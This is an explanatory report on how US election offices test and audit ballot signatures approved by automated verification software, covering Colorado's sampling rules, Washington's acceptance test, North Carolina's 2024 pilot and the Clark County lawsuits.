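# Auditing ballot signatures approved by software: Colorado's sampling rule and other county methods

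## What signature software decides and what an audit can check

Many US election offices use signature verification to decide whether a mailed ballot came from the right voter. The voter signs the outside of the return envelope, and the office compares that signature with one or more signatures already in the voter's record, called reference signatures. If the office finds a match, it opens the envelope and sends the ballot to be counted.

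In some small offices, people compare every signature by eye. Larger offices often start with signature software, which scores how similar two signatures are (vendors sell it as "automated signature verification"). If the score is high enough, the software accepts the signature (a software approval), and the office can count the ballot without anyone having looked at the envelope.

Colorado requires people to review a random sample of the ballot signatures that software approves. The state raised the sample from 2% of approvals to 5% in August 2021. Other election offices have a person check every approval, or only the approvals with the lowest scores. How many mistakes each method can find depends partly on how the software approves signatures.

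### From scan to score

A camera in a mail sorting machine photographs the signature on the envelope, and the software compares that image with a reference image from the voter registration database. *Signature Verification and Cure Process*, a 2020 guide for election officials from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists several problems that can spoil the comparison before it starts. If the signature box on the envelope is too small, part of the signature can fall outside the scanned area. The reference image may be more than ten years old, come from an electronic signing pad, or be missing because nobody scanned the old paper record.

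A voter can also have many reference signatures. A spokeswoman told The Colorado Sun (2020) that Colorado's elections director had 24 in his own file. Officials in the state typically start with the most recent one in the state database.

Vendors differ in how they compare two images. One of them, a Colorado company, describes its method in Parascript's *How Automated Signature Verification Supports Efficient, Reliable Vote-by-Mail Programs*. Its program runs several comparisons and combines them:

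- It breaks each signature into a sequence of pen motions, drawn from a set of 64, and looks for correspondences between the two sequences.
- It finds distinctive points in both signatures, joins them in threes, and compares the resulting triangles.
- It compares fragments of the signatures separately.
- A neural network compares more than 30 characteristics of the whole image, such as its proportions, slant and curves.

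The result is a single number, which Parascript calls a confidence value. A high value means that the same person probably wrote both signatures. The program uses its own scale, so a score of 40 does not mean that the signatures are 40% alike or have a 40% chance of matching. Only testing can show how often signatures with that score are genuine.

The election office then has to choose a threshold, the lowest score at which the software approves a signature. CISA advises offices to allow little variance, so that the software approves only near-perfect matches. The software refers any signature below the threshold to people rather than rejecting it. San Bernardino County, California, for example, refers signatures to trained staff when its software does not detect enough similarity. Peg Perl, then elections director of Arapahoe County, Colorado, told The Colorado Sun that her county's machine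 "only accepts" signatures and never rejects them.

### Referral and cure under Colorado law

Colorado permits these devices in section 1-7.5-107.3 of its Revised Statutes, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025. Generally, an election judge, who is a temporary election worker, compares the signatures. Subsection (5) lets a county clerk allow the judge to use a "signature verification device" instead. If the device finds a match, the signature is legally deemed verified and the envelope proceeds without a person having to confirm the match. The statute sets no threshold or accuracy standard, and it leaves the procedures for using the devices to rules that the secretary of state must adopt.

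The statute is slightly unclear about who reviews a signature that the device cannot match. Subsection (5) refers it to "an election judge" for comparison under the ordinary procedure, while subsection (2) refers it to two judges of different parties, who look at it together. On either reading, a signature can be rejected only if two judges agree that it does not match. If they disagree, the law treats it as matching. A judge also may not reject a signature only because the voter used initials or a common nickname.

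After a rejection, a voter can confirm a disputed or missing signature through a procedure called cure. The clerk writes to the voter within three days, and no later than two days after election day. The voter has until eight days after election day to return a form confirming that the ballot is theirs, with a copy of their identification. If the voter does not reply, or replies that they never returned a ballot, the ballot does not count and the clerk sends copies of both signatures to the district attorney. When CISA wrote its guide, not every state gave voters a chance to cure, and CISA counted 19 that required offices to notify voters of a signature problem.

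### Two errors and one threshold

The software can make two kinds of error. It makes a wrong approval when it approves a signature that the voter did not write, which can let in a ballot that somebody else cast. It makes a needless referral when the voter did sign but the score fell below the threshold.

Needless referrals take up staff time. CISA allows up to 30 seconds for an ordinary human comparison and up to three minutes for a difficult one. Needless referrals also put valid ballots at risk, because two judges may both mistakenly decide that a signature isn't the voter's. If the voter then misses the letter, the vote isn't counted. Colorado rejected about 16,000 ballots for signature discrepancies in the 2016 general election and about 13,000 in November 2018, less than 1% of the total, according to The Colorado Sun. Those totals don't show how many of the signatures were genuine. The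 Sun also cited a Colorado Public Radio investigation that found the affected voters were often young, or lived in counties with more non-white voters.

An office cannot reduce both errors by moving the threshold. As the threshold rises, wrong approvals (signatures by other people that score at or above it) can only fall or stay the same, while needless referrals (voters' own signatures that score below it) can only rise or stay the same.

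In an invented example, an office receives 10,000 envelopes, of which the right voters signed 9,990 and other people signed 10. At a threshold of 40, the software approves 3,000 of the valid signatures and one of the others. People have to examine the remaining 6,999 envelopes, nearly all of which have valid signatures. At a threshold of 25, the software might approve 6,000 valid signatures and three of the others, which would cut the human workload to 3,997 envelopes but triple the wrong approvals. At a threshold of 60, it might approve only 1,000 signatures, all of them valid, and leave people with 9,000 envelopes to examine.

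The office needs better scores to improve on both counts at once. These could come from better software, clearer scans or newer reference signatures. CISA notes that the number of signatures the software accepts depends on the quantity and quality of the reference signatures, and can rise over time as those improve. The same threshold can therefore produce quite different results in two counties that run the same program.

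### Why audits look at approvals

Audits of signature software usually cover only the approvals, because people already examine every referral. If the software refers a good signature, an election worker can still accept it. Wrong approvals get no second check unless the office adds one, and they are hard to undo. In Clark County, Nevada, for example, staff separate ballots from their envelopes and do not keep the two in matching order, so tracing a ballot back to its envelope would be difficult.

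CISA recommends checking random samples of software approvals throughout the election to confirm that "the human eye would reach the same conclusion". It also recommends similar samples of human decisions to find workers who need more training or supervision. Colorado adopted a separate 2% check of human decisions in December 2025.

An audit of approvals cannot measure needless referrals, but an office can estimate them from its ordinary records by counting the referred signatures that its staff later accepted.

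A second limit affects every audit method. The reviewer, the person who re-examines a signature in an audit, sees two images and does not know who signed. The audit therefore records a correct approval when a forgery is good enough to pass both the software and the reviewer. It also records a wrong approval when the reviewer refuses a voter's own untidy signature that the software had approved. An audit directly counts the approvals that a reviewer would have refused, and how close that count is to the number of wrong approvals depends on how accurate the reviewers are.

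### The Clark County dispute

In October 2020 a threshold became the subject of a lawsuit, *Kraus v. Cegavske*. Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, had bought a ballot sorting system called Agilis to handle the surge in mail ballots during the pandemic. On 23 October, 11 days before the presidential election, Donald Trump's campaign and the Nevada Republican Party sued the county's registrar of voters, Joseph Gloria, and Nevada's secretary of state, Barbara Cegavske. Among other things, the plaintiffs wanted the county to stop using Agilis.

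They claimed that Gloria had deliberately set the threshold too low. Adam Laxalt, a co-chair of the Trump campaign in Nevada, said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Judge denies request to stop mail ballot counting in Clark County* (2020) that the machine matched signatures at only 40 percent when the manufacturer recommended 50. Dan Kulin, a county spokesman, confirmed to PolitiFact (2020) that the setting was 40, on a scale from zero, which would let every signature through, to 100. He denied that the manufacturer recommended any setting. PolitiFact asked the manufacturer and got no answer, and the lawsuit included no document from the company, so there is little evidence for either side's version.

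Kulin also said the county chose the number after staff ran tests and "concluded that 40 would accept all the signatures that are obvious matches". That is a sensible way to limit needless referrals. But as Kulin described it, the test checked whether the software would accept good signatures, not how many bad ones it would accept at the same setting.

The plaintiffs' main evidence was indirect. By 22 October, 1.45% of Clark County's returned ballots had needed a signature cure, against 3.78% in Churchill County, which did not use the machine. PolitiFact pointed out that Churchill had the highest rate in the state. The comparison is also weak because people were still making most of the decisions in Clark County, so its low cure rate owed at least as much to staff as to the machine. Kulin put the software's share of approvals at about 30%. If people examined the other 70% and only 1.45% of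 all ballots needed a cure, then staff accepted roughly 98% of what the software referred to them.

Judge James Wilson denied the petition on 29 October. His order, an exhibit to the Nevada Secretary of State's *Secretary of State's Opposition to Ex Parte Application on Order Shortening Time* (2022), contains neither the setting of 40 nor the 30% share. Wilson noted only that the county was using the same setting as in its June primary. Testimony at the hearing does support the 30% figure. *Declaration of Gregory L. Zunino in Support of Opposition* (2020) reports testimony that Agilis authenticated about 30% of signatures and left 70% to election workers. The Nevada Independent's *Judge rejects Trump campaign effort to slow down* (2020) also attributes the 30% figure to county officials' testimony.

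Wilson's ruling does not prove that the software works, since a court can reject a claim of error for lack of evidence without anybody having measured the error rate. He found that the plaintiffs had no standing because they had shown no injury, and that nobody had presented evidence of any Agilis error. He recorded that county staff had tested Agilis by matching signatures manually, but gave no results. He also rejected the argument that Nevada law required a person to check each signature, and found that without the machine the county would miss its deadline for certifying the count. Zunino, a lawyer for the state, said the testimony had shown Agilis to be "highly reliable", but Wilson made no such finding.

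The Nevada Supreme Court refused on 3 November to halt the use of Agilis during the appeal. Two days later the plaintiffs reported a proposed settlement that would give observers a better view of ballot copying but would leave the signature software in place.

A second suit, *Stokke v. Cegavske* (2020), did allege a specific wrong approval. Jill Stokke said that when she tried to vote in person on election day, she learned that the county had already accepted a mail ballot in her name. She said she had not signed it and believed that Agilis had approved the signature. The suit also alleged that the county scanned signatures below the 200 dots per inch that the manufacturer required. Federal judge Andrew Gordon found too little evidence to stop the use of the machine and denied the request (Snyder, 2020, *Federal judge blocks another attempt to stop use of signature verification machine*).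 Even if somebody did forge Stokke's signature, a person could have accepted it, since people handled about 70% of envelopes. To settle a complaint like hers, an office needs a record of who or what approved each signature.

### How much of the work the software does

Clark County's software has since approved a smaller share. Hill reported in *How many mail ballots make it through the signature verification machine?* that the machine typically accepted 20% to 25% of envelopes and that bipartisan teams examined the rest. The article is undated but appears to come from the 2024 election. The county had two machines by then, each able to process about 18,000 signatures an hour. A county spokeswoman said that forms on which voters update their signatures help raise the share the machines accept.

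Automatically approving even a modest share of signatures saves a lot of work. By 2 November 2020, Clark County voters had returned more than 389,000 mail ballots, according to The Nevada Independent. Approving 30% of them automatically would spare people about 117,000 comparisons, which would take more than 970 hours at CISA's limit of 30 seconds each. No person would check the signatures on those ballots unless an audit selected them.

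Colorado's use of the software is harder to quantify. The Colorado Sun reported in 2020 that "some large counties" used it, including Arapahoe. Arapahoe used its machine only for early ballots and had election judges compare every signature on election day and the day before. Parascript wrote the same year that Denver ran every ballot through signature software, which verified "a large percentage", but did not give the figure. Outside Colorado, Wilson's order lists Cook County in Illinois, Salt Lake City and Houston as places that used Agilis. This information is six years old and may understate current use.

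None of these figures is an error rate. A machine that approves 25% of signatures may be wrong about none of them or about hundreds. Parascript claims its software is more reliable than well-trained staff, but the company has an obvious interest in saying so, and its paper gives no measured rate for either kind of error. Neither CISA's guide nor the *Kraus* order gives an independent error rate for election use. An office that wants to know how often its software is wrong, at its own threshold and with its own reference signatures, has to measure it.

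## Testing the software before relying on it

Before an election office relies on signature software, it can run a batch of envelopes through the program and have people re-examine the results. What the office learns depends on who picks the envelopes, who judges the signatures and what counts as a pass. Colorado requires such a test at the start of every election, and Washington requires one when a county buys the software. North Carolina tried the software in ten counties on ballots from its 2024 primary but told those counties not to re-examine the signatures the program approved.

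### Colorado's first 150 envelopes

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 7. Elections Conducted by the County Clerk and Recorder* (2024), in the version temporarily in force from January 2024, requires a county that uses the software to test it on at least the first 150 envelopes it receives in an election. The test must check the software's accuracy and ensure that it "will not accept a signature that a reasonably trained election judge would reject".

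Two officials from different parties check the signatures that the software approved, using the same procedure that election judges use for any other envelope. They sign and date a report of the approvals, which the county keeps with its election records. The county fails the test if both officials would have refused any one of the approved signatures. It must then stop using the software immediately and notify the secretary of state, and it cannot start again until the county and the secretary of state's office have found and fixed the problem.

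The rule takes the first 150 envelopes in order of arrival, so a clerk can't pick out neat signatures to help the software pass. But these envelopes aren't a random sample of the election. People who vote on the first day may differ from people who vote on the last, and the test would miss fraud that starts in the second week. To cover later envelopes, Colorado also requires a daily random sample of approvals for as long as a county uses the software.

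The test is also smaller than the figure of 150 suggests, because only approvals can show whether the software accepts signatures that a judge would reject. If the software approved 30% of envelopes, as Clark County's did in 2020, the reviewers would check only 45 signatures, and the other 105 would go to people anyway. Because the rule sets no minimum number of approvals, a county with a very high threshold might get only ten and pass after reviewing those. Even 150 approvals with no errors could not rule out an error rate of almost 2%. Since the rule requires "at least" 150, a county that wanted 150 approvals could keep testing until it had them, which would take about 500 envelopes at a 30% approval rate.

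The pass mark is also a little looser than the aim. The aim refers to what one reasonably trained judge would reject, but the county fails only if two reviewers agree that a signature should be rejected. The test requires this because Colorado needs two judges to reject a voter's signature, so the software is held to the result that people would have reached. But requiring agreement makes the test less sensitive. If each reviewer independently had a 70% chance of spotting a particular forgery, both would spot it only 49% of the time.

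It is also hard to say what a "reasonably trained" judge would reject. Under the rule, judges should accept a signature that is more likely than not the voter's, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. CCCA's *Signature Verification Audit Update* (2022), a presentation to a conference of Colorado's county clerks, lists the lack of "existing empirical standards for evaluating a signature" among the problems with auditing signatures. It also gives early results from a pilot audit in eight counties, which covered 4,410 randomly selected signatures from that year's June primary. The auditors would have accepted 43 signatures that election judges had rejected, and rejected 11 that judges had accepted. These disagreements are few, but they mean the same software could pass with one pair of reviewers and fail with another.

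In the clerks' pilot, the organizers hid the judges' original decisions from the auditors to avoid biasing them, although some counties found this difficult. The software test lacks this safeguard. Its reviewers look only at approvals, so they know that the program has already accepted every signature they see. A county could avoid this by mixing in some signatures that the software had referred and not telling the reviewers which were which.

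Before each election, the county must separately test the machine that sorts and photographs envelopes to confirm that it sorts properly, takes a clear image of the signature and links that image to the correct voter's record. The county needs both tests because the software can compare signatures badly even when the machine works perfectly.

Repeating the test at every election makes sense because the reference signatures keep changing. After an election, Colorado counties must scan the signature from each accepted envelope into the voter's record. This normally helps the software, but if it approves a forgery, the forgery becomes a reference signature. The software would then be more likely to approve the same forger's next attempt, and a reviewer who compared the new envelope with the old forgery might see a good match.

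### Washington's acceptance test

Washington requires a test earlier, when a county buys the software. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Signature verification system acceptance testing* (2007), a county auditor (the official who runs the county's elections) must make the purchase conditional on the system passing an acceptance test. The test must show that the system works as it did when the secretary of state approved it.

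The county must check that the software version, hardware model and firmware match the ones the state approved, that it has received the manuals and training, and that the system works with its election database. It must also run "a series of tests" to verify that the software does not accept signatures that the county's trained staff would refuse. These tests should include the county's own envelopes and compare the signatures on them with those in the county's records.

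Testing the software on the county's own scans and reference signatures is a good idea, because a vendor can demonstrate it on cleaner scans and newer signatures than the county has.

The regulation leaves most of the other choices to the county. It doesn't specify how many envelopes to test, how many reviewers to use or what to do when reviewers disagree. The county auditor picks the envelopes and, in most cases, certifies the results to the secretary of state. A county could therefore pass after testing only 50 tidy signatures, while another could test 5,000.

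This freedom also allows a harder test than Colorado's. A county buying software may still have images of envelopes from earlier elections, including ones that its staff refused. If it ran 200 of the refused envelopes through the program, it would learn much more about bad approvals than from 150 new envelopes, nearly all of which have good signatures. The regulation says the software should not accept the refused signatures, though not all of them would be forgeries.

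The regulation's main weakness is that it requires the test when a county buys the software, but not at each election. The county must certify the version numbers of its software and equipment, but the regulation doesn't mention the threshold. A county could pass the test with a threshold of 60 and later lower it to 40 without changing any version number. Colorado's test would cover the new threshold if the county changed it before the first envelopes arrived.

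### North Carolina's ten-county pilot

In 2023 North Carolina's legislature ordered a trial of signature software on absentee ballots, the state's term for mail ballots. Brinson Bell (2024), then executive director of the State Board of Elections, told the ten participating counties in *Numbered Memo 2024-04* that the trial was for evaluation only and would not affect whether any ballot counted. The law itself barred counties from rejecting a ballot for failing the signature check, according to WRAL's *Fact check*.

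In the pilot's first stage, the software compared the signature on each envelope with one on file, generally the voter's most recent. The State Board set a single "match sensitivity", which works like a threshold, for all ten counties. Counties accepted the signatures that the software matched without further review. In the second stage, each county's board of elections compared the remaining signatures with those on file at a public meeting and voted on whether to accept them.

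Using a single setting makes the counties easier to compare, because a stricter threshold can't explain why one county had more signatures flagged than another. But since the pilot tested only that setting, its results cannot show how many more signatures the software would have flagged at a higher one.

The boards started by presuming that the voter had signed. They could refuse a signature only if they found, beyond a reasonable doubt, that it had several significant and obvious differences from every signature on file, and that nothing could reasonably explain them. Brinson Bell's list of possible explanations included old age, illness, haste and an uneven writing surface. This standard is far more lenient than Colorado's "more likely than not", so a signature that failed in Colorado could easily have passed in North Carolina.

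The pilot ran late. The State Board had trouble finding suitable software, as WFAE's *Signature verification pilot behind schedule in North Carolina* (2024) reported that April. The scanners arrived only in June, months after the primary, according to Carolina Public Press, a news site that covered the State Board's eventual report to the legislature. The software examined 2,235 ballots and flagged 239 of them, or almost 11%. After people had reviewed the flagged signatures, only six still failed:

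| Software's decision | Result of human review | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Match | No review | 1,996 |
| No match | Accepted | 233 |
| No match | Still failed | 6 |

Reviewers accepted more than 97% of the signatures the software flagged. In Rowan County, the software flagged 24 of 308 ballots, and reviewers accepted all but one. The county's elections director, Sharon Main, said the voters whose ballots needed further review had an average age of 67, and that their signatures were often recognizable but shakier than the ones on file.

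Old age was one cause, but the software also had trouble when voters wrote outside the signature box or when it had to compare ink with a digital signature. Such comparisons were likely to be common. According to Brinson Bell's memo, most of the signatures on voter registrations came from the state's motor vehicle offices, where people sign an electronic pad with a stylus, and some voters had signed online absentee requests with a mouse or a finger.

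The pilot is good evidence of how often the software refers ballots needlessly. About one ballot in ten went to a board that then accepted it. The boards' decisions don't prove that all 233 signatures were genuine, especially as the standard for refusal was so high. The comparison also slightly favors the boards, which could look at every signature on file. But it would be surprising if more than a few of the 233 were forgeries, and a state using this software at this setting should expect to refer roughly a tenth of its voters needlessly.

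The pilot provides almost no evidence about wrong approvals, because nobody reviewed the 1,996 matches. Even if somebody other than the right voter had signed 50 of them, the software would have flagged the same 239 signatures, the boards would have accepted the same 233, and the State Board would have sent the legislature the same figures.

This design can even make bad software look good. A program that approved every signature, including scribbles, would flag nothing, take up no time at board meetings and finish the pilot with no needless referrals. Bertie County's elections director told Carolina Public Press that the pilot had gone well, with only one ballot needing a second review. That may well mean the software worked, but a county whose software approved signatures too easily would have had the same experience.

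North Carolina's software matched 1,996 signatures, or 89% of the total, about three times Clark County's share in 2020. Differences in the software, the reference signatures or the settings could explain the gap. But an office has more need to know how accurate the approvals are when a program approves more signatures.

People could have checked all 1,996 matches in less than 17 hours, spread across ten counties, at CISA's limit of 30 seconds each. By comparison, Durham County alone spent 80 staff hours on the pilot, and the state spent more than $450,000, mostly on equipment.

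The debate after the pilot was mostly about delay, cost and false alarms, the things the pilot had measured. Jay DeLancy, who runs a group called the Voter Integrity Project, had once urged legislators to fund signature software, but after reading the results he said there were better ways to spend the money. Main worried that her staff could not fit the extra work into the state's new counting deadlines. Halifax County's director, Kristin Scott, wanted much more accuracy testing before any statewide use.

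North Carolina has since introduced signature checks through guidelines for county officials, which the State Board approved in September 2026. Opponents sued, and WFAE's *Lawsuit seeks to block new NC mail-in ballot processes* (2026) quotes their complaint that the board had defined no clear standards and had not told counties what to do when they could not verify a signature. If that is right, counties now have less guidance for checking real ballots than Brinson Bell gave them for a trial that could not affect any ballots. In October, a federal judge declined to block the guidelines, according to WFAE's *Gov. Stein encourages in-person voting, citing 'rejection rate' for mail-in ballots* (2026).

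### Adding known forgeries

Reviewing approvals would have made North Carolina's pilot more useful. But even with that review, the pilot, like Colorado's test, could catch the software approving a forgery only if the batch contained one, and it might not.

Suppose that somebody other than the voter signs 10 in every 10,000 envelopes, as in the earlier invented example, and that these envelopes arrive at random. There is then an 86% chance that the first 150 envelopes include none of them, in which case the county's test can't show whether the software accepts forgeries. Colorado's test would still catch some bad software, because reviewers also refuse a few untidy signatures by real voters, and a program that approved everything would approve those too. But a clean result could simply mean that the sample contained no signatures that reviewers would refuse.

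An office can measure how often the software approves forgeries by including in the test signatures that it knows the voter did not write. If it adds 100 of these and the software approves four, the software approves about 4% of forgeries like those at the threshold tested. The office doesn't need a reviewer to decide which of these approvals were wrong, because it already knows that all 100 signatures are forged. It can also give the same 100 signatures to its staff to see how many they would accept.

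How well the software detects forgeries depends heavily on the kind of forgery. The easiest to detect are those in which another person writes the voter's name, or their own, without trying to copy the voter's signature. This can happen innocently, and Colorado's rule has a procedure for people who return their ballot in the envelope of someone they live with. Software should refer nearly all of these for human review. A copy by someone who has practised from a sample of the voter's signature is harder to spot. The appendix to Brinson Bell's memo lists signs of such copying, including slow and deliberate strokes, hesitation marks where the writer lifted the pen, and large dots of ink where a stroke begins or ends. Some of these may be hard to see in a small scan. Software that stops all the easy forgeries could still approve many careful ones, so an office should report the two results separately.

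If the software allows it, an office can create easy test cases with almost no work by comparing each envelope with a different voter's reference signature. A thousand ordinary envelopes would provide a thousand signatures that should not match, so any approval would be an error. The test would quickly expose a threshold that was far too low.

Careful forgeries take more work. The simplest method is probably to have staff provide reference signatures and then imitate one another's. Using real voters' signatures would raise legal problems in some places. North Carolina, for instance, allows only authorized election officials to copy or trace a voter's signature, so a county there could not simply give a handwriting expert a file of signatures to copy. The office would also have to put the forgeries on the same envelopes used for real ballots, photograph them with the same camera, and keep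 the test envelopes out of the count.

Neither Colorado's rule nor Washington's regulation requires the test to include known forgeries, but both allow it. Colorado's 150 envelopes are a minimum, so counties can add forgeries to them, and Washington's county auditors can add whatever they like to their own set of test envelopes.

A seeded test can't show how many wrong approvals happen in a real election, because that also depends on how many people forge signatures. If the software approves 4% of forgeries, a county should expect 0.4 wrong approvals when there are 10 forgeries among its envelopes and 40 when there are 1,000. To find out how many wrong approvals there actually were, the county has to look at the signatures the software approved during the election.

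## Colorado's sampling rules, from 2% to 5%

Since at least December 2017, Colorado counties have had to draw a daily random sample of the signatures the software approved and have election judges re-examine them. The secretary of state raised the sample from 2% to 5% in August 2021.

The old 2% sample of software-approved signatures, which Colorado replaced in 2021, is easy to confuse with the 2% check of human decisions that the state adopted in December 2025. A statement that Colorado audits 2% of signatures could refer to either rule.

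### Where the 2% came from

In April 2013, the Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2013) required a county clerk to test signature-verification software before using it in an election but set no minimum number of test envelopes. Once the software had passed, the rules did not require anyone to check the signatures it approved, even in a daily sample.

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2017), as adopted that December, contain most of the present system. Counties had to test at least 150 envelopes before relying on the software. They then had to draw "at least one in every fifty machine-verified signatures daily", have judges from different parties review them, and keep a signed report. So the 2% sample began between April 2013 and December 2017.

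The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2020), as adopted that July, repeat the 2017 provisions on signature software word for word. The 2% sample was therefore still in force in November 2020, when the Trump campaign was challenging Clark County's software in court.

The old rule required a county to stop using the software immediately if it "fails the audit", but did not define failure. Two judges reviewed each signature, and the rule didn't say whether one judge's objection was enough. It also didn't say how many bad approvals counted as failure.

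Suppose two judges re-examined 60 approvals and agreed that one was wrong. One clerk might have stopped the software that afternoon, another might have kept using it because 59 out of 60 seemed like a good result, and both could have claimed to be following the rule.

State law provided a partial answer. The rule required the judges to follow the ordinary legal procedure for comparing signatures, which counts a disagreement between two judges as a match. That suggests one judge's objection was not enough. But clerks had to work this out for themselves, and the ordinary procedure did not help them decide how many errors both judges had to agree on before the result was a failure.

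### The August 2021 amendments

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Permanent Adoption* (2021), dated 26 August, filled the gap. Under the amended rule, the software fails if it accepts even one signature that both judges agree they would not have accepted.

The same amendments raised the sample from 2% to 5% of approvals. They also required each clerk to send the secretary of state a report on the audited ballots within 90 days of election day.

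The larger sample adds some work, but not much. If a county's software approves 30,000 signatures during an election, judges must review 1,500 of them instead of 600. At CISA's limit of 30 seconds for an ordinary comparison, a pair of judges would need 12.5 hours over the whole election instead of five. One person would need 250 hours to check all 30,000.

It's unclear why the state chose 5%. The secretary's official statement of reasons explains the changes to the software rule only as a way to "further establish procedures for using and testing signature verification devices". It doesn't explain why 2% was too small or why 5% would be enough, and it doesn't mention any wrongly approved signature that the smaller sample had missed.

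The office gave fuller explanations for some other changes in the same notice. For example, it justified new limits on access to voting systems by describing requests from unaccredited outsiders and a recent case in which an unauthorized person had gained access.

State law leaves details such as the sample size to the secretary's rules. Many of the August amendments carried out two election laws that the legislature had passed that spring, but the office did not tie the larger sample to either law. The office therefore chose the 5% itself, and a future secretary could change it through the same process, without a new law.

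The office held a public hearing by webinar on 3 August 2021. It also published the written comments and added them to the official record. Those comments are the best place to look for arguments about the percentage or complaints from clerks about the extra work.

A fixed percentage is easy to apply because a clerk can work out the day's quota from the number of approvals alone. But a county with few approvals ends up with a very small sample, which may reveal little about its software.

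### One day's audit

Suppose a county's software processes 8,000 envelopes in one day and approves 2,400. People examine the other 5,600. Under the 5% rule, the county must draw at least 120 of the approvals for review, up from 48 under the old 2% rule. Because the percentage applies only to approvals, the 120 signatures make up 1.5% of the day's envelopes.

The sample must be drawn at random, but the rule doesn't specify how or by whom. A clerk who took every twentieth approval from a list would probably get a reasonable sample, though not a strictly random one. A random number generator would be better, and it would also make it harder to predict which approvals the judges will see.

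The rule requires an audit of "each" device. If the county ran the software on two machines, and the first approved 1,500 signatures and the second 900, it should draw 75 from the first and 45 from the second. If it instead drew all 120 from the combined signatures, chance could leave too few from one machine in the sample, and a fault in that machine would be easier to miss.

The wording also leaves some room for interpretation. A county could draw five signatures from each successive hundred, or draw all 120 from the whole list at the end of the day. Drawing from each hundred guarantees that the sample covers the whole day and lets the judges start before the day's last envelope arrives.

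On a day with few approvals, 5% may not be a whole number of signatures. With 30 approvals, it would be 1.5. Since the rule requires at least 5%, the county should round up and review two.

Next, two election judges from different parties compare each selected signature with the voter's signatures in SCORE, the statewide registration database. The selected signatures appear on a printout or file called the Automated Signature Recognition report. The screen may show only one voter's signature at a time. Colorado requires judges who check signatures to take a training course at least once every election cycle.

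If the judges need more evidence, they look in SCORE for other documents the voter has signed. They may also consider other handwriting on the envelope, such as the address or the date. The rules let judges count similarities in this writing but don't mention differences. Since January 2024, the county's camera has had to photograph the whole side of the envelope with the signature, so the judges may be able to see the other writing without finding the paper envelope.

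The rule doesn't specifically address software that matches a signature to the wrong member of a household. Suppose Ana and Ben live together, Ben mistakenly signs the envelope printed with Ana's name, and the software matches his signature to hers. If election judges notice the mix-up, under Colorado's procedures they count the ballot as Ben's, provided it is otherwise valid. The judges would therefore have accepted the ballot but not the match. A careful clerk should treat this case as a failure, because the software matched a signature to somebody who didn't write it.

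When the judges finish, they sign and date the report, and the county keeps it with its other election records. The next day the county draws a new sample.

The rule requires the county to draw the sample daily but sets no deadline for reviewing it. A county that drew 120 signatures on Tuesday and reviewed them on Friday could argue that it had complied, even though the software would have gone on approving signatures for three days. Delay also matters because the county has to separate each ballot from its envelope after verifying the signature, so that nobody can tell how the person voted. If the judges find a bad approval after that, the county can no longer pull out the ballot.

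### Why one judge's doubt is not enough

Whether an approval passes the audit depends on how sure the judges have to be. Judges must accept any consistent signature, which the January 2024 version of the Colorado Secretary of State's rules defines as one that is "more likely than not to be the signature of the voter".

Nobody can put an exact probability on a signature, but as an illustration, a judge who thinks there is a 60% chance that the voter signed must accept the signature. The judge may refuse it only if the chance seems to be 50% or less. An approval can therefore pass the audit even if both judges have substantial doubts about it.

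The audit is also more tolerant because both judges must reject a signature for it to count against the software. Suppose one judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the voter signed, and the other thinks there is a 55% chance. On average, they think the voter probably didn't sign, but only the first judge would reject the signature, so the software passes. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Verification of signatures*, a voter's ballot signature is also accepted when the judges split.

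Preventing a single doubtful judge from rejecting a ballot makes sense as a way to protect voters, because otherwise many more people would have to prove that they had signed their own envelopes. The rule is less obviously right for an audit, where a judge's concern doesn't harm any voter, although it does apply the same test to the software as to people.

A county could learn more from the same test by counting the signatures that only one judge would have refused. The daily rule requires the judges to sign the report but not to note these split decisions. If one judge objected to ten of the 120 approvals and the other objected to none, the software would pass just as if neither had objected. Ten split decisions might mean that one judge is too strict or that the threshold is too low. With a count, a clerk could look into the cause before the software failed the test.

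Outside observers can't make the software fail an audit either. Colorado lets parties, candidates and ballot campaigns appoint watchers to observe election work, including signature checks. Until 2021, a clerk could let watchers refer a signature reviewed by a single election judge to a bipartisan pair of judges for a second look. The Colorado Secretary of State repealed that provision in the August 2021 amendments, saying state law did not let watchers take a direct part in accepting or rejecting signatures.

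The "more likely than not" wording is newer than the 5% sample. The 2017 and 2020 rules only instructed judges to follow the secretary of state's signature guide, and the August 2021 amendments renumbered that instruction without changing it. The new wording was in place by January 2024. The Colorado Department of State (2023) listed stronger signature verification procedures among the aims of its rule changes that year, so the standard may date from then.

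Audit results from different years may not be directly comparable. If judges became more willing to accept doubtful signatures after the state spelled out the standard, the software would seem to improve even if nobody had changed it.

### The 2025 rule for human decisions

People make mistakes with signatures too, and Colorado has long required clerks to audit the judges who check them. Until recently, though, the state set no sample size. In 2017 and 2020 the rules told clerks to audit signature judges "periodically". By January 2024 clerks had to audit every judge on every day that the judge checked signatures, but a clerk could still have complied by looking at one signature per judge per day.

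The old rule also required clerks to retrain or remove a judge who had an unexplained, irregular rate of accepting signatures, rejecting them or having decisions overturned. An irregular acceptance rate is a useful warning, but a judge with a normal rate can still accept the wrong signatures.

The Colorado Department of State's *Notice of Permanent Adoption* (2025), dated 22 December, introduced a minimum. Over the whole election, a county must review a random selection of at least 2% of the decisions by each judge or bipartisan team, or 50 decisions, whichever is less. The cap takes effect at 2,500 decisions:

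| Decisions by one judge | Minimum number to review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

A judge who spent 30 seconds on each signature would reach 2,500 in about 21 hours of work. In a large county, many judges will probably pass that number within a week, and the share of their decisions that the county must check will then fall below 2%.

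The reviewers can be election judges or county staff, as long as they have completed signature training that the secretary provides or approves. They may work alone or in pairs, but they can't review their own decisions. They must record the results in detail on a form the secretary has approved. If the clerk concludes that a judge or team is applying the procedures incorrectly, the clerk must retrain them or take them off signature work.

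Reviewers must check a judge's decisions on the same day or the next business day, until the county has checked enough. This helps the clerk catch a confused judge early. But it also seems to let a county check 50 of a judge's decisions in the first two days and none for the rest of the election, when the judge may be tired or rushing through the ballots that arrive at the end. A county can avoid this by spreading the 50 checks over the judge's working days.

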